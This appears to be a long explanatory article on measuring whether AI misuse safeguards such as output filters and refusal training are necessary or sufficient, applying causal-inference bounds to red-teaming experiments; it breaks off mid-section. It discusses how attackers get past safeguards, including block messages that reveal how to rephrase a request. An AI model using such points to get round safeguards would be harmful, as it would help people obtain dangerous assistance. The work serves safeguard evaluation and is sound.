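# Testing whether an AI safeguard is necessary or sufficient to prevent harmful model behaviour

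## What it means for a safeguard to be necessary or sufficient

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. These models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. A model that helps a student with virology homework may also be able to help someone else with a biological weapon, so developers add safeguards. They then attack their own safeguards or pay others to do it, a practice called red-teaming, and report how rarely the attacks succeeded.

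Whether the safeguard caused that result is a separate question. A safeguard is necessary if the harm would have occurred without it, with everything else still in place. It is sufficient if, under stated conditions and against a stated attacker, it prevents harm that would occur without it. A safeguard can have either property without the other.

### Capabilities, elicitation and kinds of safeguard

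A dangerous capability is, roughly, something a model can do that brings a malicious user closer to serious harm. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present *FUSE*, a framework for testing such capabilities, which describes a path with three stages: the model has hazardous knowledge, the attacker gets past the defences, and the resulting answer is good enough to act on. Models with similar knowledge can differ in how readily they hand it over. When Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge scores, but they scored 89.9 and 60.2 respectively on a 100-point scale of resistance to escalating pressure.

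Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show a capability or behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some common methods, such as writing better prompts, giving the model tools like a web browser, and picking the best of several answers. The gains can equal those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training, so a tester who asks only once may badly underestimate the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the EU's code of practice for AI developers must use elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage.

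Data filtering is a safeguard applied before training. It removes hazardous material from the text a model learns from, to keep the model from developing harmful capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) suggest in the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapon development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. They add that developers struggle to find every harmful document in large training datasets.

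Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers often write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them, a technique that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as almost ubiquitous among leading models.

An input or output filter is separate from the model and doesn't change it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which one filter screens each request before it reaches the model, and another reads the request and answer together and blocks the answer if it is harmful. The paper's hypothetical developer also checks customers' identities and bans suspicious accounts.

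These differences affect how hard it is to test a safeguard by removing it. A developer can switch off a filter in moments. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so removing it requires a different version of the model. Clymer and colleagues use a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to answer every request. To undo data filtering, the developer would have to retrain the model with the hazardous material included.

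### Five explanations for a clean result

Suppose a developer reports that the model gave no harmful help in 1,000 attempts. Five explanations fit this result equally well, the most obvious being that the safeguard worked.

The model may have lacked the harmful capability. If it cannot design a pathogen, none of the 1,000 people who ask will get a design from it, with or without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats inability as a core argument that a model does not need heightened safeguards. Inability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but not a good reason to credit its filter. It is also hard to establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

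A high safety score may be due to a different safeguard from the one being credited. In the FUSE tests, three Claude models returned neither text nor an error message in 67.8 to 78.6 percent of turns, which Jin and colleagues read as a sign of filtering between model and user. Their scoring gave empty replies nearly full marks, so the scores describe the whole service rather than the model alone. When they kept only conversations without empty turns, Opus 4's score fell from 89.9 to 69.4, while Opus 4.5's fell only from 99.6 to 98.8. Opus 4's high score therefore seems to be due to filtering rather than refusal training. The evidence is only suggestive, because the remaining conversations were a select group (37 out of 298 for Opus 4.5) and may have been milder than the rest. Jin and colleagues could not switch off the filter to check.

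A safeguard may also hold up in a test because the attackers were weak. A test in which a thousand people each ask once and give up is large but easy to pass. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. More generally, the Singapore Consensus says that the worst behaviour a test finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

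Finally, the scoring may have missed some harmful answers. Another language model, called a judge, often decides whether each answer was harmful. Jin and colleagues had three human experts re-mark 50 of the conversations. The judge had scored the models' defences 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and the gap was widest where the experts saw the most serious failures. Simple rules can also misclassify answers. In a separate part of the same study, a program recorded a refusal whenever it found a stock refusal phrase in the first 500 characters of an answer, even when the model went on to say more.

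An agent that does no harm because it crashed can also be mistaken for one that a safeguard stopped. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), a study of AI agents in cybersecurity, warns that a failed command, a missing file or a dropped connection does not establish a refusal.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. It matters which ones do, because they have different consequences when the model or its deployment changes. If the model merely lacked the capability, its successor may have it. If a filter prevented the harm, the protection may disappear wherever the company offers the same model without that filter.

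### The two tests

Both definitions are counterfactual because they depend on what would have happened to the same attack or attacker if the safeguard had been set differently. Courts reason this way when they ask whether damage would have occurred "but for" the defendant's wrong. CLIC's *Factual causation*, a guide to the law for the public, describes a man with arsenic poisoning whom a hospital doctor sent home without a proper examination. The hospital was not liable because the man would have died even with proper care. Proper care was therefore not a sufficient safeguard against his death. The question of necessity arises when a patient is treated and survives, and we ask whether he would have died without the treatment.

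The test for necessity starts from a situation where the safeguard is on and no harm occurs. The tester switches the safeguard off, changes nothing else, and checks whether harm appears. The test for sufficiency starts from a situation where the safeguard is off and harm does occur. The tester switches the safeguard on and checks whether the harm stops.

In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes necessity from sufficiency and gives each an exact definition and a probability. In his account, necessity concerns the particular event, while sufficiency concerns what a cause generally tends to bring about. A house fire would not have broken out without oxygen, but nobody would offer oxygen as the explanation, because rooms full of oxygen seldom burn.

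A safeguard can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. For example, a single attacker might want one piece of harmful help from a model with refusal training and an output filter. Suppose the attacker gets the help when both safeguards are off, but not when both are on. Whether the filter is necessary or sufficient then depends on what happens when only one of them is on.

| The filter is | Only the filter on | Only refusal training on |
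|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | No harm | Harm |
| Only necessary | Harm | Harm |
| Only sufficient | No harm | No harm |
| Neither | Harm | No harm |

The filter is both necessary and sufficient if the attacker can get past the refusal training but the filter blocks the answer every time.

A filter can be necessary but not sufficient. Suppose an attacker could use either written instructions or working software. The filter catches only the instructions, and the model refuses only to write the software. Removing either safeguard would let the attacker get something they can use.

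If the filter and the refusal training would each stop the attacker alone, the filter is sufficient but not necessary, because the model would still refuse without it. The refusal training is unnecessary in the same sense, because the filter would still stop the attacker. Developers hope for this redundancy when they layer safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth, so calling a safeguard unnecessary is not a criticism of it. A developer who took these two results as permission to remove both safeguards would let the attacker through.

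The filter is neither necessary nor sufficient if, for example, it is designed to catch chemical weapons content and the attacker wants malware, which the model refuses to write. The model's refusal prevents the harm, and the filter contributes nothing.

The table does not cover models that lack the capability. No safeguard is necessary for such a model, and sufficiency cannot be tested because there is no harm to prevent.

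### Relative to whom, and to what

Whether the table counts a safeguard as necessary or sufficient depends on which other safeguards are running. The filter that was only necessary is insufficient on an otherwise unprotected model, because the attacker can still get the software. If the model already has refusal training, the attacker succeeds through the written instructions, and switching on the filter stops them, so the filter is sufficient in that setting. For a related reason, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on each major version of a service separately, since a company may sell one model with different safeguards to different customers.

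The attacker and the attacker's budget matter just as much. Clymer and colleagues are unusually specific about both. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it. A filter that stops this attacker may barely delay a well-funded laboratory.

Whether a safeguard held also depends on the threshold for harm. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. If an attacker extracts an answer graded 0.3, the safeguard failed if the threshold is 0.2 but held if it is 0.5.

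In practice, necessity and sufficiency both come in degrees. Of 1,000 attacks that fail, a filter might have been necessary to stop 40 and redundant for the other 960. To assess sufficiency, Clymer and colleagues plot how many harmful requests each red-teamer fulfils against the time spent evading the safeguards, then estimate whether that much extra effort would deter a real attacker. This seems more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, because few safeguards hold against unlimited time.

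### Why the usual evidence is not enough

The figure developers most often quote is the attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have obtained the harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this rate depends on how successes are counted. If a request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each try, its success rate over a single try is 1 percent. One published comparison counted a request as a success if any of 392 tries worked. Under that rule, the same request would have a success rate of 98 percent (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

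Judges distort the figure as well. If α is the true rate, the rate a study should expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

In one illustration, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are still 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

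Even a perfectly measured rate would not show whether a safeguard is necessary or sufficient, because it covers only one setting of the safeguard. A success rate of 2 percent with the filter on is a large improvement if the rate without it is 60 percent, but if the rate without it is also 2 percent, the filter had no measurable effect.

Comparing attack success rates before and after a safeguard is added usually doesn't isolate the safeguard's effect, because other things change over the same period. Suppose attacks succeed 30 percent of the time in February, the developer adds a filter in March, and by April the rate is 5 percent. In those weeks the developer may also have updated the model and patched known weaknesses, and the best attackers may have moved on to another company's product. Pearl calls this confounding, meaning that the groups being compared differ in more than the cause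 under study. Bengio and colleagues stress that models, safeguards and attackers' methods all keep changing together. They also chart a gradual fall in attack success across models released from April 2024 to July 2025, but each point is a different model, so the decline can't be attributed to any one safeguard. Confounding can also make a good filter look useless, if attackers improve just as it is added.

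The remedy is to run both settings side by side. The experiment compares two or more conditions, called arms, such as filter on and filter off. The arm without the safeguard is the control. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the logic with an imaginary drug trial, in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40 percent of those on standard care. The comparison makes sense because patients were assigned to treatments at random and survival was measured over the same three years in both groups.

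To test a filter, researchers might randomly assign 200 attackers to the same model with or without the filter, keeping the time limit and scoring the same. They can't observe how a given attacker would have done in the other group, but random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and persistence. The researchers can therefore use the group without the filter to estimate how the other group would have done without it, provided that certain conditions hold, such as attackers in different groups not sharing tips. They also have to decide whether to leave refusal training on for both groups, which measures what the filter adds to it, or turn it off for both, which measures what the filter can do alone.

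## Calculating necessity and sufficiency from a two-arm experiment

Suppose the researchers run this experiment with 100 attackers in each arm. Each attacker gets one day, which counts as one attack. If 60 attacks succeed with the filter off and 15 succeed with it on, the filter clearly works. It is less clear how often the filter was necessary, because some of the 85 attacks that failed with it on would have failed anyway.

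Pearl defines three probabilities for questions of this kind. His definitions apply to any cause and effect, such as a drug and a death. Here the cause is the safeguard and the effect is that the attack fails.

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of attacks that would have succeeded with the safeguard off, among those that failed with it on.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of attacks that the safeguard would have stopped, among those that succeeded with it off.
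- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all attacks that would succeed with the safeguard off and fail with it on.

Researchers can't read any of these straight off the results, but they can work out a range for each.

### Four types of attack

Every attack has one result with the safeguard off and one with it on, so there are four possible types.

| Type of attack | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
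|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | Harm | Harm |
| Never succeeds | No harm | No harm |
| Stopped by the safeguard | Harm | No harm |
| Helped by the safeguard | No harm | Harm |

PNS is the share of attacks that the safeguard stops. Ang Li and Pearl sort people into the same four types, for instance to find customers who would buy a car only with a discount.

Each attacker is in only one arm, so the researchers see only one of the two results. If an attack fails with the filter on, the filter may have stopped it, or it may be an attack that never succeeds. If an attack succeeds with the filter off, it may be one that always succeeds or one that the filter would have stopped. Quite different mixtures of types can therefore produce the same 60 and 15:

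| Per 100 attacks | Filter helps none | Filter helps 5 | Filter helps 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the filter | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Always succeed | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Never succeed | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Helped by the filter | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Successes with the filter off | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Successes with the filter on | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Random assignment makes the mixture similar in both arms, but doesn't reveal what it is. Even testing a million attackers would only give very precise estimates of the two success rates, and all three columns would still be possible.

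The same uncertainty arises in medicine. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) describes a hypothetical trial in which headaches clear up for 30 percent of people who take aspirin and 12 percent of those who don't. If someone takes aspirin and recovers, the probability that the aspirin was responsible could be anything from 0.6 to 1, because the trial shows the recovery rates with and without aspirin but not how many people would recover either way.

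An attack's type may also vary from one try to the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes the related point that two models can refuse the same request and still differ greatly in how likely they were to give a harmful answer. The types therefore describe a single attempt rather than a permanent property of an attacker or prompt. Researchers can at least replay a written attack in both arms, which they can't do with a person's day of work.

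### From two harm rates to a range

Write *a* for the harm rate with the safeguard on and *b* for the rate with it off. The attacks that succeed with it off are those that always succeed and those that the safeguard stops. The attacks that succeed with it on are those that always succeed and those that it helps. In shares of all attacks,

*b* = always succeed + stopped

*a* = always succeed + helped

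Subtracting one line from the other removes the attacks that always succeed:

*b* − *a* = stopped − helped

The average effect of a safeguard is thus the share it stops minus the share it helps. Since the share it helps can't be negative, the share it stops must be at least *b* − *a*, and it can't be below zero either. There is also a ceiling. Every stopped attack succeeds with the safeguard off, so the share can't exceed *b*. Every stopped attack fails with the safeguard on, so it can't exceed 1 − *a*. Hence

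max(0, *b* − *a*) ≤ PNS ≤ min(1 − *a*, *b*)

Jin Tian and Pearl derived these bounds in 2000, along with others for studies in which people choose their own treatment. They treated the shares of the types as unknowns and found the largest and smallest values that fit the data. The bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions. In the example, the outer columns of the table above show the mixtures that reach the two bounds.

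The other two probabilities follow by division. With the safeguard on, a share 1 − *a* of attacks fail, and these include all the stopped ones. With the safeguard off, a share *b* succeed, and these again include all the stopped ones. So under random assignment

PN = PNS / (1 − *a*)

PS = PNS / *b*

With 60 successes in the arm without the filter and 15 in the arm with it, PNS lies between 0.45 and 0.60, PN between 0.53 and 0.71, and PS between 0.75 and 1. The filter was therefore necessary for between 45 and 60 of the 85 failures in its arm. It would have stopped at least 45 of the 60 successes in the other arm, and perhaps all of them.

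A developer with these results would probably report that the filter cut successful attacks by 75 percent. That figure is (*b* − *a*)/*b*, the lower bound for PS. It is a reasonable summary of sufficiency, but it does not measure necessity.

PN and PS can differ greatly. Suppose that only 6 of 100 attacks succeed with the filter off, and none with it on. The lower and upper bounds for PNS are then both 0.06, so PNS is exactly 0.06. PS is 1, because the filter stopped every attack that would have succeeded without it. PN is only 0.06, because 94 of the 100 attacks would have failed without it. The attackers may have been weak, the model may have lacked the capability, or another safeguard may have caught the attacks. The developer can truthfully report that no attack got past the filter, even though the filter changed the outcome in only 6 percent of cases.

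Even the perfect score for sufficiency is uncertain here because it rests on six attacks. Zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true harm rate of about 3 percent, and at that rate PS could be as low as 0.5.

A low PN is also not a reason to remove the filter, because it applies only to the attackers and model tested, and stronger attackers would probably raise the PN.

The calculations above treat harm as either present or absent. Researchers need more general formulas for graded harm or for safeguards with more than two settings. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that a recent set of these formulas also gives sharp bounds.

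### Safeguards that help attackers

The range would disappear if the researchers knew that the filter never helps an attacker. This assumption is called monotonicity. It sets the "helped" share to zero, which leaves

PNS = *b* − *a*, PN = (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), PS = (*b* − *a*)/*b*

or 0.45, 0.53 and 0.75 in the main example. These are the lower ends of the three ranges, so anyone who wrongly assumes monotonicity will understate how often the filter was necessary and how often it was sufficient.

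An experiment can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If attacks succeed more often with the safeguard on, the safeguard must be helping some of them, which violates monotonicity. If they succeed less often, it may still be helping some while stopping more. Dawid and colleagues consider monotonicity a strong, perhaps too strong, assumption because it concerns the outcomes of the same case with and without the safeguard, and only one of them can be observed.

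How plausible it is to assume that a safeguard never makes an attack succeed that would otherwise fail depends on the safeguard and the attack. If the attack is a single written request and the model gives the same answer in both arms, an output filter can only deliver or withhold that answer, so the assumption holds. It isn't guaranteed to hold for refusal training, which changes the model and may change its answers in unexpected ways.

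Monotonicity is most doubtful when the attacker is a person and the safeguard gives feedback. For example, an attacker might ask a vague question. With the filter off, they get a vague answer, conclude that the model is useless and give up. With the filter on, they get a message naming the kind of content that caused the block. They now know that the model has useful information and roughly how to change their request, and they get the answer later that day. The filter helped this attacker, though a message that gave no reason might not have.

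A safeguard could cause many attacks to succeed without changing the overall success rate. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that a change with an average effect of zero can still hurt a sizeable group. If 30 percent of attacks succeed both with and without a filter, the filter may be doing nothing, or it may be stopping 30 percent of attacks and causing a different 30 percent to succeed.

Researchers who can't assume that the filter never helps an attack succeed can still narrow the bounds with a weaker assumption. If they can argue, perhaps after interviewing the attackers, that it helps at most 5 percent of attacks, then in the main example PNS lies between 0.45 and 0.50, PN between 0.53 and 0.59, and PS between 0.75 and 0.83.

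Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get single values from a different assumption, independence. Here, this means that an attack's result with the filter off does not help predict its result with the filter on. PNS is then *b* × (1 − *a*), or 0.51, which makes PN 0.60 and PS 0.85. They warn that the assumption is inappropriate when a hidden factor affects both results, and attackers' skill is such a factor.

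Skill probably makes success in the two arms positively correlated, since people who can beat the filter would usually also succeed without it. If so, PNS lies between 0.45 and 0.51. This assumption seems easier to defend than either independence or strict monotonicity, though it could fail for a filter with very informative block messages.

### Narrowing the range with more data

Researchers can also narrow the range by recording more about each attacker before the experiment starts. Statisticians call such characteristics covariates. Suppose half the attackers in each arm are novices and half are experts:

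| | Attackers per arm | Successes, filter off | Successes, filter on | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Experts | 50 | 40 | 15 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 | 15 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The last row averages the two above it. The totals are the same as before, but the upper bound has dropped from 0.60 to 0.55. Reaching the old upper bound required that no attack could succeed in both conditions. This is impossible among the experts because 40 succeed with the filter off and only 35 fail with it on, so at least five must be able to succeed either way. PN now lies between 0.53 and 0.65, and PS between 0.75 and 0.92.

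The lower bound didn't move, because the filter reduced success in both groups. Dawid and Musio (2021) explain in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* that the bound rises only if the treatment has opposite effects in different groups. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which a drug raises recovery from 12 to 60 percent in half the patients and lowers it from 24 to 12 percent in the other half. The probability that the drug caused a given recovery is at least 0.5 if we ignore the groups and at least 0.67 if we use them. Raising the bound for a safeguard would require finding a group of attackers whom the safeguard helps on balance.

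On real data, covariates can narrow the bounds only modestly. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which covariates lowered the upper bound for the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from 0.237 to 0.168 but left the lower bound at zero.

Each group of attackers needs enough people in both arms, so splitting them by every recorded characteristic can make the groups too small. Deja describes a simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics, which make 32,768 possible groups. Even with five million people in the experiment and another five million outside it, only 529 groups had more than 1,300 people in both samples. Deja's own method merges people into a few groups according to how their characteristics relate to the results. In simulations with 1,500 people, it achieved 80 to 85 percent of the narrowing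 possible with the full set of characteristics. It chooses the groups using one part of the sample and applies them to the other, because groups chosen and tested on the same people partly reflect chance.

Records of what happened during the attack can also narrow the range for PN. If the filter acts only by blocking, and it never blocked anything during an attacker's day, it can't have stopped that attacker. If the log shows that it blocked something in 50 of the 85 failed attacks, it was necessary for at most 50 of them, and the range shrinks from 0.53–0.71 to 0.53–0.59. Dawid and colleagues study this kind of intermediate step, called a mediator, in cases where researchers record it in the trial but not for the individual in question. The mediator data lower the upper bound but don't change the lower one. In one version of the aspirin example, the range falls from 0.6–1 to 0.6–0.76.

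The available data are often incomplete. For example, one study might report results by attackers' skill and another by the topic of the request, with no data on the two together. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows how to combine such partial information in a single calculation.

Observational data, from people who chose for themselves whether to have the treatment, can also narrow the range, because people's choices can reveal something about their type. In an invented vaccine trial by Li and Pearl, 53 percent of people stay healthy with the vaccine and 48 percent without it, so PNS could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.52. Adding data from 1,500 people who made their own choice narrows the range to 0.33–0.41.

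The example is unusual, however, because few real choices would reveal so much about how the vaccine affects the person choosing. Its numbers imply that about 95 percent of the people who chose the vaccine would have stayed healthy without it, whereas only 32 percent stayed healthy with it. The vaccine harmed most of the people who chose it and would have helped most of those who didn't.

Li and Pearl also give a formula for how much observational data can be expected to narrow the bounds, if every observational result compatible with the trial is equally likely. For the 60-against-15 experiment, the lower bound for PNS would rise by 0.03 on average and the upper bound would fall by 0.04. A developer could collect the data by adding a third group of attackers who choose which version of the model to attack, but the expected gain is so small that it would probably be better to record the attackers'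 skill and keep the filter's logs.

### How many attackers are enough

The ranges so far don't account for sampling error in the measured rates. With 100 attackers per arm, the 95 percent margin of error is about ±0.12 for the difference of 0.45 and about ±0.10 for the rate of 0.60. Allowing for both, PNS could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.70. Testing more attackers would narrow this range towards the original 0.45 to 0.60, but no further.

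Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculated that estimating each bound for PNS to within 0.05 requires 1,921 people in an experiment and another 1,921 in an observational study. An earlier method required 6,147. In their simulations, estimates from 120 people were very noisy, those from 481 still varied a good deal, and those from 1,921 stayed close to the true bounds.

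The figure of 1,921 is for the worst case. Cheng and colleagues found that the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 people, but they averaged over 1,000 simulated studies, and a developer usually runs only one, whose error may be larger than the average. By the same worst-case reasoning, an experiment with no observational data would need about 1,537 attackers, or about 770 per arm. Recruiting that many people would be expensive, but automated attacks could easily reach that number.

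Splitting attackers into groups also tends to make the estimated range too narrow. The lower bound is the largest of several noisy estimates and the upper bound is the smallest, so noise tends to push the lower bound up and the upper bound down. In Deja's simulations, standard 95 percent intervals covered the true bound as little as 78.5 percent of the time. Using one part of the sample to choose the formula and the other to calculate the bound raised the minimum coverage to 93 percent.

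### Whether the safeguard prevented one particular incident

A different problem is to determine whether a filter prevented an attack in a particular incident. For example, someone may have asked a model for malware and given up after the filter blocked the request.

Courts separate this kind of question from questions about average effects. Dawid and Musio describe a case in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it caused theirs (specific causation). The court would consider general causation only for the highest dose. In the two cases it examined closely, it found that the women could not establish specific causation.

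The aspirin trial shows why the second claim is harder. Someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin needs only the two recovery rates, 30 and 12 percent. Once they have taken it and recovered, both events are known, and the question is whether the aspirin caused the recovery. The trial only narrows the probability that it did to between 0.6 and 1. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), some of this uncertainty would remain even with the best possible data on general effects.

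For Tuesday's attack, the corresponding range would be 0.53 to 0.71 if two conditions hold. The attacker must resemble those in the experiment, which Dawid and Musio call exchangeability. Whether the attacker faced the filter must also be unrelated to how the attack would have gone, which they call ignorability. Random assignment ensures ignorability within the experiment, but Tuesday's attacker was not randomly assigned. If capable attackers avoid well-protected products, the remaining attackers may be people who would have failed anyway, and the lower bound of 0.53 would be too high.

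Tian and Pearl show how large the error can be with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Under monotonicity, the drug would be responsible for only one in eight deaths among those who took it. But when patients choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Half the patients are non-users, so their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. The trial found the same death rate without the drug, so none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug was responsible for every death among them.

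Courts have often used a simpler rule, under which a product probably caused an injury if it more than doubles the risk. The rule follows from the lower bound for PN, which is above 0.5 whenever the ratio of the two rates is above 2. For a safeguard, the relevant rates are failure rates rather than success rates. Here they are 85 and 40 percent, a ratio of 2.1, so under the two conditions above the filter was probably necessary on Tuesday. A ratio below 2 would not have shown that the filter was probably unnecessary, because the upper bound might still be well above 0.5. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes confusing this kind of excess fraction with the probability of causation as a common fallacy.

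Comparing risks can also miss the effect of a safeguard that only delays attackers. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example in which an exposed person dies earlier than they would have unexposed, but both dates fall within the study. The proportion who die is the same either way, so comparing risks does not reveal the harm. Similarly, if the filter delays an attacker's success from day 2 to day 9, an experiment that counts successes after two weeks will show no effect.

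"Without the filter" can also mean several things. The company might have run last year's filter instead, or trained the model to refuse more often. The attacker might have tried again the next day. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to hold fixed in the imagined world "a matter of imagination rather than science". They say it should suit the problem at hand, and that no choice is right in every context. In the Lipitor case, one could compare the highest dose with a lower dose or with none. A company that says its filter prevented an attack should therefore say what it is comparing the filter with.

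Some statisticians object to using these probabilities for decisions at all. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call that approach "dangerously misguided". They think a decision should depend only on what is likely to happen under each option, not on what would have happened under the option not taken. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, the policy that looks best on counterfactual grounds will generally let more people die than one chosen as Dawid and Senn recommend.

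The same can happen with safeguards. Suppose a developer regards an attack that succeeds because of its filter as five times as bad as one that the filter fails to stop. In the most pessimistic mixture for the main example, the filter stops 60 of every hundred attacks and causes 15 others to succeed. Since 15 × 5 is more than 60, the developer removes the filter, and successful attacks rise from 15 to 60 per hundred. The developer needed only the two harm rates and the filter's costs to decide whether to keep the filter.

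Tian and Pearl would reply that a person's history can matter to a decision. They imagine a patient who has survived without a drug and is thinking of starting it. In the trial, the risk of death with the drug was 1.6 percent, but for someone known to have survived without it, the risk could be as high as 3.1 percent. A developer is in a similar position if attackers have already beaten its unprotected model and the developer wants to know whether a filter would stop them.

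The disagreement matters less if the developer can run the right experiment. Tian and Pearl note that the best way to measure the patient's risk would be a randomised trial on people in the same position. The developer could likewise recruit attackers who have already succeeded and randomly assign them to face the model with or without the filter. These attackers will have learned from their first success, so the result would apply to experienced attackers and might understate how well the filter stops newcomers.

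## What random assignment must guarantee

The necessity and sufficiency calculations start from the harm rate in each arm. They are worth doing only if the difference between the two rates is due to the safeguard. Random assignment can ensure this, but only under several conditions, most of which are hard to meet in red-teaming. This section again uses the main example, in which 60 of 100 attackers succeed against a model without a filter and 15 of 100 other attackers succeed against the same model with the filter.

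### Comparable attackers

The two arms need attackers of similar skill, persistence and knowledge. If people choose which version of the model to attack, the best attackers may pick the protected one because it is the more interesting challenge, which would make the filter look weaker than it is.

In a small experiment, chance can produce the same imbalance. If five of ten attackers are experts and researchers split the ten at random into two arms of five, at least four of the experts will end up in the same arm about one time in five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 recommendations for trials of how AI affects people's performance. For any trial with fewer than 500 participants, it advises sorting people by skill and experience and then randomising within each group. Researchers should measure skill before they assign anyone,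 because an attacker who has spent a day being blocked by a filter may rate their own ability lower than before.

### Only the safeguard differs

Both arms need the same model version, the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the same time limit, and the same instructions and pay.

Experimenters can easily lose track of which model version they are testing. *ACEA* (2026), a platform that pits automated attackers against defended models, had to match a log of requests to the times of each run to work out afterwards which four models it had tested. Running both arms at once gives some protection, because a silent update then reaches both at the same moment.

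Pay and working conditions also tend to change between rounds of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how the organisers of a red-teaming programme revised it for a new generation of filters. They replaced limited credits with free access, gave participants the test questions and marking guides, raised the rewards for methods that work on many questions at once, and paid a bonus for detailed answers. These changes were sensible, but they could account for differences between the old and new results, as could the new filters.

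Red-teaming instructions matter more than one might expect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then had a language model rewrite each of five real sets of instructions for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An automated attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 yielded a usable result.

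Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1 percent) than when they left it undefined (18.7 percent), and less often with medium-length instructions (14.9 percent) than with short (18.0 percent) or long ones (19.2 percent). Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

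The results for type of harm and level of detail are firmer than the others because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied those two features. Length, examples and definitions came largely from the five original texts, which differed in other ways too. Human attackers may also respond to instructions differently from automated attackers. Still, if only the arm without the filter had instructions with examples, a gap of this size would make a useless filter appear to stop a third of attacks.

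The two arms need to match only in what the researchers control. A filter may slow attackers down, annoy them and make them send more prompts, and these differences are part of its effect. Researchers should therefore give everyone one day to work, but not equalise the number of prompts they send.

### Hidden assignments

Whoever enrols the attackers must not know which arm the next attacker will join. An organiser who wants the filter to do well and knows that the next place is in the filter arm may save it for a weaker candidate, perhaps without meaning to. The simplest precaution is to have a computer reveal each assignment only after the attacker has enrolled.

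Keeping attackers from knowing which arm they are in is harder once they start, but worth attempting, because people behave differently when they believe a defence is present. In the Tularosa study, an experiment in conventional computer security, professional red-teamers spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network, and some faced decoy systems. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that those who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. According to *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), the study had 130 participants, and those aware of the deception took much longer to act.

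If researchers mention the filter only to the arm that has it, they will measure the combined effect of the filter and the announcement. They can avoid this by telling everyone that the model may have a filter. Many attackers will discover the filter the first time it blocks them, but the filter causes that discovery, so the effects of the discovery belong in the result. A developer that publicises its safeguards may want to include the deterrent effect of the publicity, but the result will then apply only where attackers know about the filter.

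Graders are easier to blind, because the researchers can remove the labels and shuffle the answers from the two arms together. A grader who knows an answer got through the filter may assume it can't be very dangerous.

### Attackers who share

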